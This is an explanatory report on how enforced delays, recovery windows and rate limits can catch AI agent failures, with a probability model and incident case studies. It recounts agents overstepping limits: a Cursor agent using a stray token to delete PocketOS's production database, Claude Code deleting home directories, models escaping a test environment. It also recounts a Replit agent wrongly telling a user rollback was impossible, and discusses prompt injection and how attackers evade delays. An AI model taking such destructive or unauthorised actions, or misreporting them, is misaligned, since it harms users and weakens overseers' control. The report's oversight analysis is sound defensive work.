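# Which AI agent failures enforced delays can and cannot catch

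## What enforced delays on AI agents are

An enforced delay on an AI agent is a wait that the surrounding system imposes between the agent's decision to act and the action's lasting effect. The agent should have no way to shorten it. The delay gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake while it can still be stopped or fixed, which is also why email programs, banks and file systems have long imposed such waits on people.

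### Agents and tool calls

In this report, an *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* similarly describes agents as perceiving and acting on their environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts can look up an unpaid invoice, write to the supplier and pay it, whereas a chatbot asked about the invoice only writes a reply.

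A language model only produces output such as text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names an operation (send an email, delete a file) and fills in the details. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. Other software runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which may then write another request. A long task can involve hundreds of these rounds.

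A delay can be added at that hand-over, where the receiving software can run the operation at once, wait an hour or refuse. The model's output can't change this unless the model can also reach the software's settings. Who can install the delay depends on whose computers run the operation. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. A company can add a delay before its client tools run, but not inside a server tool. The outside service that carries out the request, such as a bank, can also add its own delay. An instruction telling the agent to "wait ten minutes before you delete anything" is not an enforced delay, because the agent may fail to follow it.

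Without a delay, an agent can finish a harmful act before anyone has read about it. If it makes a tool call every two seconds and its supervisor checks the log every ten minutes, it makes 300 calls between checks, any of which could have deleted a database. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, expresses this problem as the ratio of the time available for a decision to the time a competent person needs to review it. If a reviewer needs five minutes and the action is only useful within one, the ratio is 0.2, and a person can't approve each action in time. An enforced delay can raise the ratio, but only for actions that can wait. A payment due on Friday can be held for a day, but blocking a cyberattack in progress usually can't be delayed.

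### Four forms of delay

A *hold* is a delay before an action takes effect, during which someone can cancel it. Gmail's "Undo Send" is an everyday example, which waits up to 30 seconds before sending a message. AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution*, a page for interface designers, recommends holds for agents that send emails, commit code or charge payments. The user sees a countdown of five seconds to several minutes and can cancel with one click. The page also describes the countdown as often more trustworthy than a confirmation box, but gives no measurements to support this.

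A *recovery window* is a period after an action when its effect can still be undone. A computer's recycle bin provides one, as does a phone's "recently deleted" album, which typically keeps photos for about a month. Commercial versions can be much shorter, like the 48 hours that the cloud host Railway allows for restoring deleted data. Unlike a hold, a recovery window lets the action take effect immediately. If an agent deletes the database behind a shop's website, the site is down until someone restores the database, even if every record is recovered.

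Under a *minimum age rule*, an agent may not use new material, such as a software release, until that material has been public for a set time. Many people do this with their phones, waiting a couple of weeks to install a new operating system so that others run into the bugs first. The person who waits doesn't have to inspect anything, because other people find the problems. This makes the rule different from a hold that depends on one particular user looking at a screen.

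A *rate limit* caps how many actions, or how much value, an agent may handle in a given time. If a cash machine limits withdrawals to $500 a day, a thief with a stolen card and its PIN needs ten days to empty a $5,000 account. An owner who blocks the card after three $500 withdrawals loses $1,500. Calling this a "delay" is a bit of a stretch, because no single withdrawal takes longer than usual, but the cap does slow the total loss. The possible loss is roughly the cap multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice and step in.

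### What silence means

Delays and approval steps can both give a person a chance to intervene before an agent's action takes effect. An approval step holds the action until someone approves it, but a delay ends on its own, so its designer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. This *expiry rule* determines whether the action goes ahead or the system cancels it when the hold ends.

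Suppose a small company uses an agent to read invoices and schedule payments. At 5 p.m. on Friday, the agent schedules a $4,000 payment to a supplier with a 48-hour hold and notifies the bookkeeper, who won't see the message until Monday. If the system lets payments go ahead when nobody responds, the money leaves at 5 p.m. on Sunday. If it drops them instead, the payment lapses then and somebody has to schedule it again. If the company had used an approval step rather than a delay, the request would still be in the queue on Monday morning.

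| Nobody responds over the weekend | The payment was correct | The payment was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, go-ahead rule | The supplier gets the money | The money has gone to the wrong place |
| Hold, drop rule | The supplier is still unpaid, and the request has lapsed | No money is lost |
| Approval step | The supplier is still unpaid, and the request is waiting | No money is lost |

Which expiry rule is safer depends on the case. Dropping a wrong payment does no harm, but dropping staff wages or an insurance premium can do real damage. The go-ahead rule makes most sense when the agent is usually right and failing to act would be harmful, while the drop rule makes most sense when a wrong action would be much worse than a late one.

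A hold with a drop rule is an approval with a deadline, because somebody still has to approve the payment. The go-ahead rule makes a delay less work than an approval, because the bookkeeper can ignore every correct payment and step in only for the wrong ones. But silence then counts as consent, whether she checked the payment and found it fine or never saw the message. Recovery windows also treat silence as consent, since the deletion becomes permanent if nobody opens the recycle bin in time.

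### From undersea vehicles to language models

The idea of giving a person a limited time to stop a machine is much older than AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is an MIT review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It contains a ten-level scale for dividing work between a human and a computer. The scale runs from the human doing the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out, to the computer deciding whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone.

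Levels 5 to 7 of the scale, as reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), are the ones that matter for delays. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is an approval step. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which is a hold with a go-ahead rule. At level 7, it does the whole job and reports afterwards, so mistakes can only be undone during a recovery window.

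Later wording of level 6 dropped the requirement that the human have adequate time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) prints a simplified scale from Sheridan's 1992 work, in which the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Under the 1978 wording, a system that gave two seconds' warning of a complicated manoeuvre wouldn't have qualified. It does under the 1992 wording, which a designer can satisfy with any time limit, so someone has to check separately whether the limit is long enough.

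In *Automation as alien*, an article for people who work in aviation, Sheridan (2014) kept the "restricted time" level but warned that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, "in some cases much longer than the system designers expect". He described an air traffic controller whom an alert interrupts during an unrelated task. Before helping, the controller has to look at the screen, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft involved.

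The veto level still appears in working rules. A 2019 British industry code for autonomous vessels under 24 metres, reprinted in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), has a level called "Delegated". The vessel declares what it intends to do, the operator may object "during a certain time", and after that the vessel acts. One level down, at "Directed", it acts only on a command or with permission.

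The scale has not held up especially well as a theory of how to design automation. Tsamados and colleagues note that it lacks proper guidance for use in different settings, that critics have complained it is not empirically validated, and that it has become less relevant even to its creators. It is still useful as a vocabulary because it distinguishes between asking before acting, warning before acting and reporting afterwards.

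*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers when a person should check the work of a language model with access to a user's email. In its running example, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to the boss, and the assistant instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient. The paper distinguishes "pre-facto validation", which means checking an action before it runs, from "post-facto validation", which means letting it run and judging the outcome. It favors post-facto validation in many cases, because predicting what code will do by reading it is hard, while looking at the result is often easy. According to the paper, checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

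Letting an agent act first is tolerable only if its mistakes do little lasting harm, so Patil and colleagues built GoEx, a program that runs a model's actions with two protections, one of which is undo. For files, GoEx can keep earlier versions and restore them. For databases, it can have the model write a reverse operation and test it on a small mock database, which lets other users keep working but relies on the model getting the reversal right. Alternatively, it can leave the change uncommitted until the user confirms it or rolls it back, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows the system down. For online services such as Slack, a messaging program, GoEx looks for a known reverse call, or has the model write one if there is none, and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe the aim as letting the model be "wrong at most once". Some actions are unacceptable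 even once, and developers who need guarantees can restrict the agent to calls they know to be reversible.

The other protection is "damage confinement", for actions that can't be undone. It limits what the agent can touch, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. How tight the limits should be depends on what the user can tolerate. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of giving the agent access to a bank account. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says reversibility "converts an error into a cost", and unlike these limits, it lets the agent keep its abilities.

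GoEx has no countdown, but its undo has a time limit. Patil and colleagues point out that nobody can unsend an email after a while, and that signs of an error may arrive late, when other work already depends on it. Judging the outcome afterwards therefore works only if the judgement comes before the undo stops working, which is the same limit a recovery window has. Neither of GoEx's two protections works well for their example of a misdirected email, because undo comes too late and removing the permission to send would also have blocked the message to the boss. A hold of a few minutes could have stopped the misdirected email, provided that the user looked at the recipient's name.

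### The kinds of failure

That proviso is easier to meet for some failures than for others. The sorting that follows goes by what went wrong and by how the harm unfolds, so a single incident can belong to more than one kind:

- Some failures are simple mistakes that anyone would recognise once they had happened, such as deleting the wrong folder.
- In others the agent misunderstands its instructions and competently does something that its user never wanted.
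- An agent may also act on malicious content, as in *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction, or when the agent installs a software release that somebody has tampered with.
- Some harms build up slowly, through many actions that each look acceptable.
- Others are complete in an instant, like the disclosure of a password.

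An enforced delay helps only if a person or another system notices the failure and stops or reverses it before the harm is permanent. For which of these failures does extra time make that likely?

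## What has to be true for a delay to catch a failure

A delay catches a failure only if five conditions hold:

1. The action passes through the delay.
2. The harm is still preventable or repairable while the delay runs.
3. A *signal*, meaning anything observable that could tell someone about the failure, appears before the delay ends.
4. Someone able to recognise the signal sees it.
5. The attempt to stop or undo the action works.

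"Someone" can be a person, a monitoring program, or another AI model. The delay prevents the harm only if all five conditions hold.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose a company puts a one-hour hold on its agent's email tool. The agent also has a web browser logged in to the same mailbox, and it uses the browser to send a customer's file to the wrong address. The message leaves at once. The manager who checks held emails would have recognised the mistake and cancelled the message, but it never entered her queue.

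Google has had a similar problem with "soft deletion", which hides deleted data from users but keeps it recoverable for a set time before destroying it. According to Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code in systems they didn't know well. The chapter recommends interfaces that make it hard for new code to bypass soft deletion.

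It isn't always obvious which actions a delay needs to cover. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions different rules would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, they could identify the action that made an attack succeed. A rule that paused changes but let the agent read freely would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated web visits as a possible way for data to leave would have paused all 29. The address of a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site, even though requesting the page looks like reading.

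Suppose an agent posts a patient's medical history in a public chat channel. The chat program lets users delete a post for 48 hours, and a colleague spots this one after ten minutes and deletes it. By then, strangers have read and copied it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that "canceling a tool call does not remove copied data". The harm was already beyond repair, even though the action had a recovery window, somebody noticed in time to use it and the delete button worked.

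The *point of no return* is the moment after which the harm can no longer be prevented or repaired. If it comes before the delay ends, the rest of the delay is useless. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of it, whoever restores it has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The chat post fails the last requirement. A hold usually avoids the problem because the action hasn't happened yet, but it doesn't when the waiting itself does the damage.

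Some failures show no sign until after the delay has ended. An agent cleaning up a customer database might merge the records of two people who share a name, leaving the discarded record recoverable for 30 days. If the mistake only surfaces eight months later, when one of them asks for an annual statement, even an attentive supervisor would have had nothing to notice in those 30 days. Google reviewed 19 of its own data recovery efforts and found that the hardest involved low-level corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released.

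The time it takes to discover a failure varies just as widely in public AI incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 of them and found that no monitoring alert fired in 19. People discovered those failures through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. Infrastructure failures typically came to light within minutes or hours, while the slowest class of failure took months. The sample favors incidents with documented harm, so the share that triggers no alert may differ among ordinary mistakes.

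People can also fail to act on a signal they have received. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital was running new trading software that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying a resulting error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. The market opened at 9:30, and over the next 45 minutes the firm sent millions of unwanted orders, which cost it more than $460 million, according to the market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013). Nobody had imposed a delay, but Knight had about an hour and a half to fix the problem before the market opened, and the time didn't help because nobody acted on the emails.

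In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spread through other computers. TinyFish, an AI agent company, reports that security software produced signals but scored them low and alerted nobody. The models first ran commands with full administrator rights outside the test environment about 105 hours before responders shut them out, and they took about 17,600 actions in that time.

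Leaving the agent to spot its own errors is unreliable too. In the trials in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem 91.6% of the time when a tool timed out, but only 58.8% of the time when it silently returned corrupted data. The 58.8% may overstate their skill, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. Agents probably act on such evidence more often than this suggests, because a sample of failed runs excludes the runs they rescued.

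Finally, noticing a failure doesn't help if the response doesn't work. Knight's staff tried to fix their problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This reactivated the old, defective code on those servers too, and the losses got worse.

A successful undo can also destroy other work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had another writer change a separate paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four test files, this removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's change. Merging the versions kept the later change, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for someone to sort out.

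Agents can't be relied on to repair damage either. Vanlightly describes in *Remediation* how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder, didn't notice that this had failed, and destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one to the nonexistent folder. It couldn't recover them. In another case, Replit's agent deleted a database and told its user that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

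*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents were about as likely to recover from a mistake whether or not they noticed it. The recovery rate was 76% either way in software engineering, and 18% versus 16% in computer-use tasks. A tested recovery system outside the agent is more likely to work, but such systems seem to be rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

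### The chance of a catch

The chance that a delay catches a failure is the chance that all five conditions hold:

**P(catch) = a × h × F(D) × n × s**

- *a* is the chance that the action passes through the delay.
- *h* is the chance that the harm is still preventable or repairable while the delay runs.
- *F(D)* is the chance that a signal appears within a delay of length *D*.
- *n* is the chance that someone able to recognise the signal sees it.
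- *s* is the chance that the attempt to stop or undo the action works.

Each factor is conditional on those before it, so the factors can be multiplied even though they aren't independent. For example, *n* covers only cases in which the action went through the delay, the harm was still avoidable and a signal appeared.

Physical security engineers have long used similar formulas. The *EASI Model*, a method for assessing defences against theft and sabotage, combines the chances of detecting an intruder, of the alarm reaching the guards and of the guards responding in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency multiplies the chance of interrupting an intruder by the chance of then defeating them.

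According to the IAEA's guidance, "only delay that occurs after the first detection" helps the guards respond. If a vault takes 30 minutes to break into but the alarm sounds with two minutes left, the guards have two minutes. In the same way, a 48-hour hold on an agent's action is too short if the signal appears in hour 47 and the reviewer needs two hours to investigate. In the formula, this is a failure of *s*, because the attempt to stop the action comes too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, has a category for cases like this, in which users see that something is wrong but don't have time to prevent the immediate consequence.

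*F(D)* is the only one of the formula's five factors that grows with the length of the delay. The product of the other four is the largest share of failures that a delay can catch, so if they multiply to 0.5, even an endless delay catches at most half.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that signals appear according to

**F(D) = 1 − 2^(−D/m)**

where *m* is the median time to a signal. Half of failures have produced a signal after time *m*, three quarters after 2*m*, and so on. Let *a* = 0.8, *h* = 1, *n* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.95, which puts the ceiling at 0.684. Now compare a failure that usually shows itself within hours, such as a broken website, with one that usually takes months, such as a subtle accounting error.

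| Chance of a catch (invented figures) | Median time to a signal: 2 hours | Median time to a signal: 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay | 68% | 1.6% |
| 96-hour delay | 68% | 3.1% |
| 48-hour delay covering every route (*a* = 1) | 86% | 2.0% |

For the fast failure, 48 hours is 24 times the median time for a signal to appear, so a signal will almost certainly have appeared and doubling the delay changes nothing. Most of the misses come from actions that bypass the delay, and applying it to every route raises the chance of a catch to about 86%. For the slow failure, doubling the delay nearly doubles the chance of a catch, but that chance starts very low, and even a 60-day delay would catch only about 34% of these failures.

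Getting a signal of the failure sooner can catch more failures than lengthening the delay. Gmail runs daily checks for inconsistencies in its stored data, and Google says its developers rely on these checks to detect data inconsistency bugs within 24 hours. If a similar check cut the slow failure's median time to a signal from 60 days to one day, the original 48-hour delay would catch about 51% of cases.

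### Proposals and outcomes

The type of delay also affects what a reviewer can notice. During a hold, she has only *proposal evidence*, which is the request, its details and whatever else she can look up. During a recovery window, she may also have *outcome evidence*, such as a dead website, an odd bank balance or an angry customer. This difference is why Patil and colleagues prefer to judge what an agent's code did rather than predict what it will do.

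A bank error in April 2024 shows that a mistake can be much easier to spot from its outcome than from the action itself. Citigroup meant to credit a customer with $280 but entered $81 trillion. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before it went through both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. An $81 trillion discrepancy in the accounts is hard to overlook, though this is only one case and the third employee may simply have been more alert.

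*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in a working agent system. People also found roughly 70% of these failures from their outcomes, by reading what the system had sent out and making remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". That share is a rough estimate from one system, and it excludes errors that automated tests had already stopped.

Which kind of evidence is more useful depends on the failure. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database called "orders-old". During a hold, this looks like routine tidying unless the reviewer finds out which programs still use the database. If the company's online shop depends on it, the shop breaks minutes after the deletion and the mistake is obvious. A recovery window therefore gives much better evidence here, but only after an outage. It also only helps if a copy survives, and the agent that deleted the company PocketOS's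 database also deleted every volume-level backup.

A wrong refund may be easier to spot before it is sent than afterwards. If an agent proposes refunding $400 to a customer who paid $40, a reviewer who compares the request with the order will see the problem straight away. Once the money has gone, the customer has little reason to complain about an extra $360, and the company may not notice until it next reconciles its accounts. If the agent instead refunds the wrong person, the customer still waiting for the money will probably get in touch.

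Recovering a mistaken payment is also harder than stopping it before it goes out. In 2020, Citigroup wired $900 million instead of a $7.8 million interest payment to lenders of the beauty company Revlon, and a two-year legal battle followed (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

Evidence from the outcome is even less useful when an agent leaks a document. If the agent attaches a list of staff salaries to an email for a customer, the first sign of trouble may be a puzzled reply from the customer, who has already read it. The useful evidence is all in the proposal, so a hold can work where a recovery window can't. But the reviewer has to open the file, because a request to send something called "Q3 summary" looks fine otherwise.

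These cases also show that the smooth curve in the invented example suits recovery windows better than holds. A held request generally either contains evidence of its error from the start or never does. Waiting longer reveals more only if new information arrives from elsewhere, such as a supplier phoning to say the bank details are wrong.

### Limits of the model

The example treats *a*, *h*, *n* and *s* as fixed, but one change to the system can alter several of them. A longer hold gives a busy reviewer more chances to look, which may raise *n*. A longer recovery window can lower *s*, because other work comes to depend on the mistake. Google warns that later transactions and changes in data formats make restoring from a backup harder over time.

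Covering more actions can also make reviewers less careful. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the rule that stopped at all 29 attack actions would also have required approval 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs. Suppose that raising *a* from 0.8 to 1 in the invented example creates so many notices that *n* falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The chance of catching the fast failure then stays at 68%.

The curve for *F(D)* also assumes that every failure eventually produces a signal, but some never do. The formula counts all catches equally, so a delay that stops a hundred trivial errors but misses one ruinous error scores very high. It also leaves out the harm done before a catch, such as a day of lost sales, and the harm done by delaying correct actions.

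The figures are even less reliable against an adversary. If 80% of accidental failures pass through a delay, *a* is 0.8 for accidents, but an attacker who knows of a route the delay doesn't cover can use it every time and reduce *a* to zero. For this reason, the IAEA judges a site by its most vulnerable path rather than by an average. An attacker can also lower *F(D)* by keeping quiet until the recovery window closes, *n* by flooding the reviewer with false alarms, and *s* by destroying the backups first.

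Even without an adversary, a single catch rate for all of an agent's failures would be misleading. If half the failures were like the fast one in the example and half were like the slow one, a 48-hour delay would catch about 35% of them but miss nearly all of the slow ones.

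## Simple mistakes that are obvious once made

In a simple mistake, the agent deletes, overwrites or sends the wrong thing, and anyone affected can see that something is wrong without knowing the agent's instructions. If it deletes a folder of wedding photos, the owner finds out as soon as she looks for them.

The plan behind such a mistake is often sensible. Adversa AI, a security company, collected nine public cases, spanning fourteen months, of coding agents destroying data. The agent was usually attempting an ordinary task, such as clearing a cache, and the damage came from a detail of the command, such as a misplaced quotation mark.

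Recovery windows work best for wrongful deletions. People usually notice missing data quickly, so the window doesn't need to be long. Deletion is also unusually easy to postpone, as Google does with soft deletion.

A recycle bin doesn't help if an agent saves a blank spreadsheet over a full one, because the old version never goes into the bin. The owner needs a version history, which keeps earlier copies of each file. For a misdirected email, like the one in GoEx's example, the owner needs a hold that delays the email before it is sent.

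### PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental businesses. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live database its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud host. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is Railway's own account of the incident.

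*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, reports that the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to Abdelwahab, the agent then found a Railway token on the user's machine. The token, which works like a password for programs, gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a statement reposted online, PocketOS's founder said that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and had no idea it could delete data.

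The agent used the token to send a single command, "volumeDelete", to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway instructions. A volume is a virtual disk, and this one held the production database. The API didn't require confirmation. The database and its volume-level backups were gone in nine seconds, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*.

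Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab writes that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* reports that, when questioned, the agent replied that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the other facts.

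Railway already delayed volume deletions made through its dashboard, the website where people manage their accounts, so customers had 48 hours to undo them. Deletions made through the API took effect immediately, and customers could not undo them.

PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, according to IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026). Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or the backups, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The founder later announced, on 27 April, that Railway had recovered the data. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has the same date, but the deletion must have happened earlier, given the length of the outage.

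Accounts also differ on whether PocketOS permanently lost any data. Halamish and Tokarev report that it had to rely partly on a three-month-old backup and permanently lost some recent data. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, also lists "significant data loss". Abdelwahab says PocketOS is back up with all its data. The reports of permanent loss probably describe the days before Railway's recovery, when PocketOS had only an old backup.

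The recovery didn't come from a delay. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups. Abdelwahab doesn't quite say that PocketOS's data came from these, but he mentions no other copy it could have come from.

Railway then made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that this is meant to keep an "overeager agent" from destroying data with one request. Railway now also delays the deletion of the volumes' backups.

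### The same gap, two weeks earlier

Railway's staff had described this gap to another customer about two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the user antjanlaban explained that a database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place. On 13 April, antjanlaban tried to fix this by deleting one volume through the API, but chose the one with the production data. The post says "I deleted" and doesn't mention an agent, so this was probably a human mistake.

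A Railway employee replied that deleting a volume through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, where Railway queues the deletion and emails the customer a link to restore the volume.

There is no sign that the data was recovered. Railway automatically closed the thread for inactivity. The user marked a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), as solved without saying why.

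Both deletions failed the first of the five conditions for a catch because neither went through the delay. The other four would probably have held if the API had offered the dashboard's 48-hour delay. The data would have survived, and the loss of a database is easy to notice. PocketOS's customers couldn't run their businesses, and antjanlaban knew roughly when the deletion happened and exactly which volume was deleted. Restoring the volume would then have taken one click on an emailed link.

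A hold might also have spared PocketOS the outage. The founder hadn't asked for any deletion, so a warning that one was coming would have alarmed him, provided he read it in time. A hold would have helped antjanlaban less. He or she had chosen the volume, believing it was the right one to delete, so a notice naming it would have given little reason to cancel.

It's not clear why Railway could recover PocketOS's data but not another customer's. Earlier in 2026, that customer lost a volume when an automated configuration tool deleted and recreated a service. The reply in davidmreed's thread, *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, was that Railway couldn't recover data from "user-initiated deletions". Yet PocketOS's deletion also used the customer's own token. Perhaps the disaster backups didn't contain the other customer's volume, or perhaps Railway made a special effort for a case that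 was getting a lot of attention on social media. Either way, customers can plan around a published 48-hour window but not around a rescue like this.

### Losing data despite a recovery window

The new window doesn't guarantee that a customer gets the data back. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, an anonymous Railway user described accidentally deleting a volume during a clean-up in July 2026. The user noticed the mistake within the 48 hours and tried to reattach the volume to a running service. The command reported success but left the data inaccessible.

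The right method was the restoration link, which Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrators. By the time the user learned this, the data was gone, though it was only development data. The first four conditions held, but the last one failed because the user didn't know how to undo the deletion. A short rehearsal with an unimportant volume would have revealed the problem and shown who receives the email, which matters if the administrator is on holiday.

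A recovery window can also apply at the wrong level. In April 2026, a fault in a customer's program, with no agent involved, deleted rows from a table of users' credits. According to the customer's thread, *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, the volume was still there but most of the expected rows were missing, so a recovery window for deleted volumes couldn't help. An agent with access to a database could likewise empty every table without deleting the volume. To recover from that, the customer needs a way to restore the database to an earlier state.

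### Deletions on a user's own computer

Many coding agents run on personal computers, where the recycle bin offers less protection than it seems to. It catches files that someone deletes by hand on the desktop, but agents mostly work through commands and scripts, which normally bypass it when they delete files.

In a case from December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was clearing out three project folders on a user's Mac and ran this command:

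`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are the folders, but the "~/" at the end stands for the user's entire home directory, as Claude pointed out afterwards (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Docker's *Coding agent horror stories*, the user lost years of project files and family photos. The command also deleted the Mac's stored passwords, which broke sign-in for every app, including Claude Code.

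A recovery window would have saved these files, because the user would almost certainly have noticed they were gone. Whether a hold would have helped depends on who or what checked the command. A person skimming it could easily miss two stray characters, but a simple program could reject any command that deletes a home directory. The program wouldn't need a delay, since it can check a command in a fraction of a second.

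The only evidence for a larger deletion, in September 2026, is one developer's word. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer alleged, in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The fullest account is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article that also draws on TechRadar's coverage.

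By that account, the developer had asked Claude Code to correct copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test area that contained 614 Windows folder links, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, in this case the originals. While clearing the test area, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed to go. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez, traces the mistake to a clean-up script that the agent had written itself.

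If these figures are right, the agent deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The developer could have restored everything with a recovery window of even an hour.

A hold might not have helped, because the request would have looked like the clean-up the developer had asked for. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a count of the files the script was about to delete, which would have shown 55,550 instead of 7,300.

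With a rate limit of 1,000 deletions a minute, the intended clean-up would have taken about seven minutes and the actual one about 55. A developer who wondered why it was still running after ten minutes could have stopped it with most of the files intact. A rate limit helps in this way only if somebody is watching, and people often leave agents to run alone. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user's report that Claude Code deleted large parts of a Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes. A five-minute hold would have expired long before that user came back, but a one-day recovery window would have had more than 23 hours left.

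### How common this kind of damage is

Halamish and Tokarev compiled the largest collection of these cases. They work for Cyera, which sells data security products and so benefits if the problem looks serious. They gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases of agents causing damage in businesses, including 188 with no outside attacker.

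The study doesn't assess recovery windows, but its four kinds of "real-world damage" suggest how far one could help:

| Kind of damage | Cases | What a recovery window could do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | Save the data, if someone notices in time |
| Service and physical disruption | 30 | Shorten some outages, but not prevent them |
| Silent integrity failure, such as invented records | 23 | Little, if the damage stays hidden until the window closes |
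| Financial harm | 19 | Little, once the money has gone |

Deletions make up 47% of the 137 cases in the table. The study also lists 59 cases of poor access control and 22 of exposed data. The categories add up to 218, not 188, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Some cases may appear in more than one category.

The true share of deletions among agent failures is probably lower. People who lose a hard drive's worth of files tend to post about it, while a company with a few wrong records may never notice. Halamish and Tokarev themselves think that organisations often miss exposed data or keep quiet about it.

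They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. Some of the rise may come from greater interest in such stories. By 2026, people were ready to blame an agent for a lost file even when no agent was involved.

### Whether backups make delays unnecessary

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and concluded that human error was responsible and AI wasn't involved. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet had cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent. They said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). The raw footage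 survived, but the editors had to start again, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

A recovery window on the server would have worked the same way whoever made the mistake. It might still have closed too early, because a finished edit can sit unopened for weeks before its broadcast. A hold would have helped only if someone had recognised the files in the request.

TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that the backup hadn't worked. A good backup would have made the deletion a minor nuisance, which raises the question of whether delays are needed at all.

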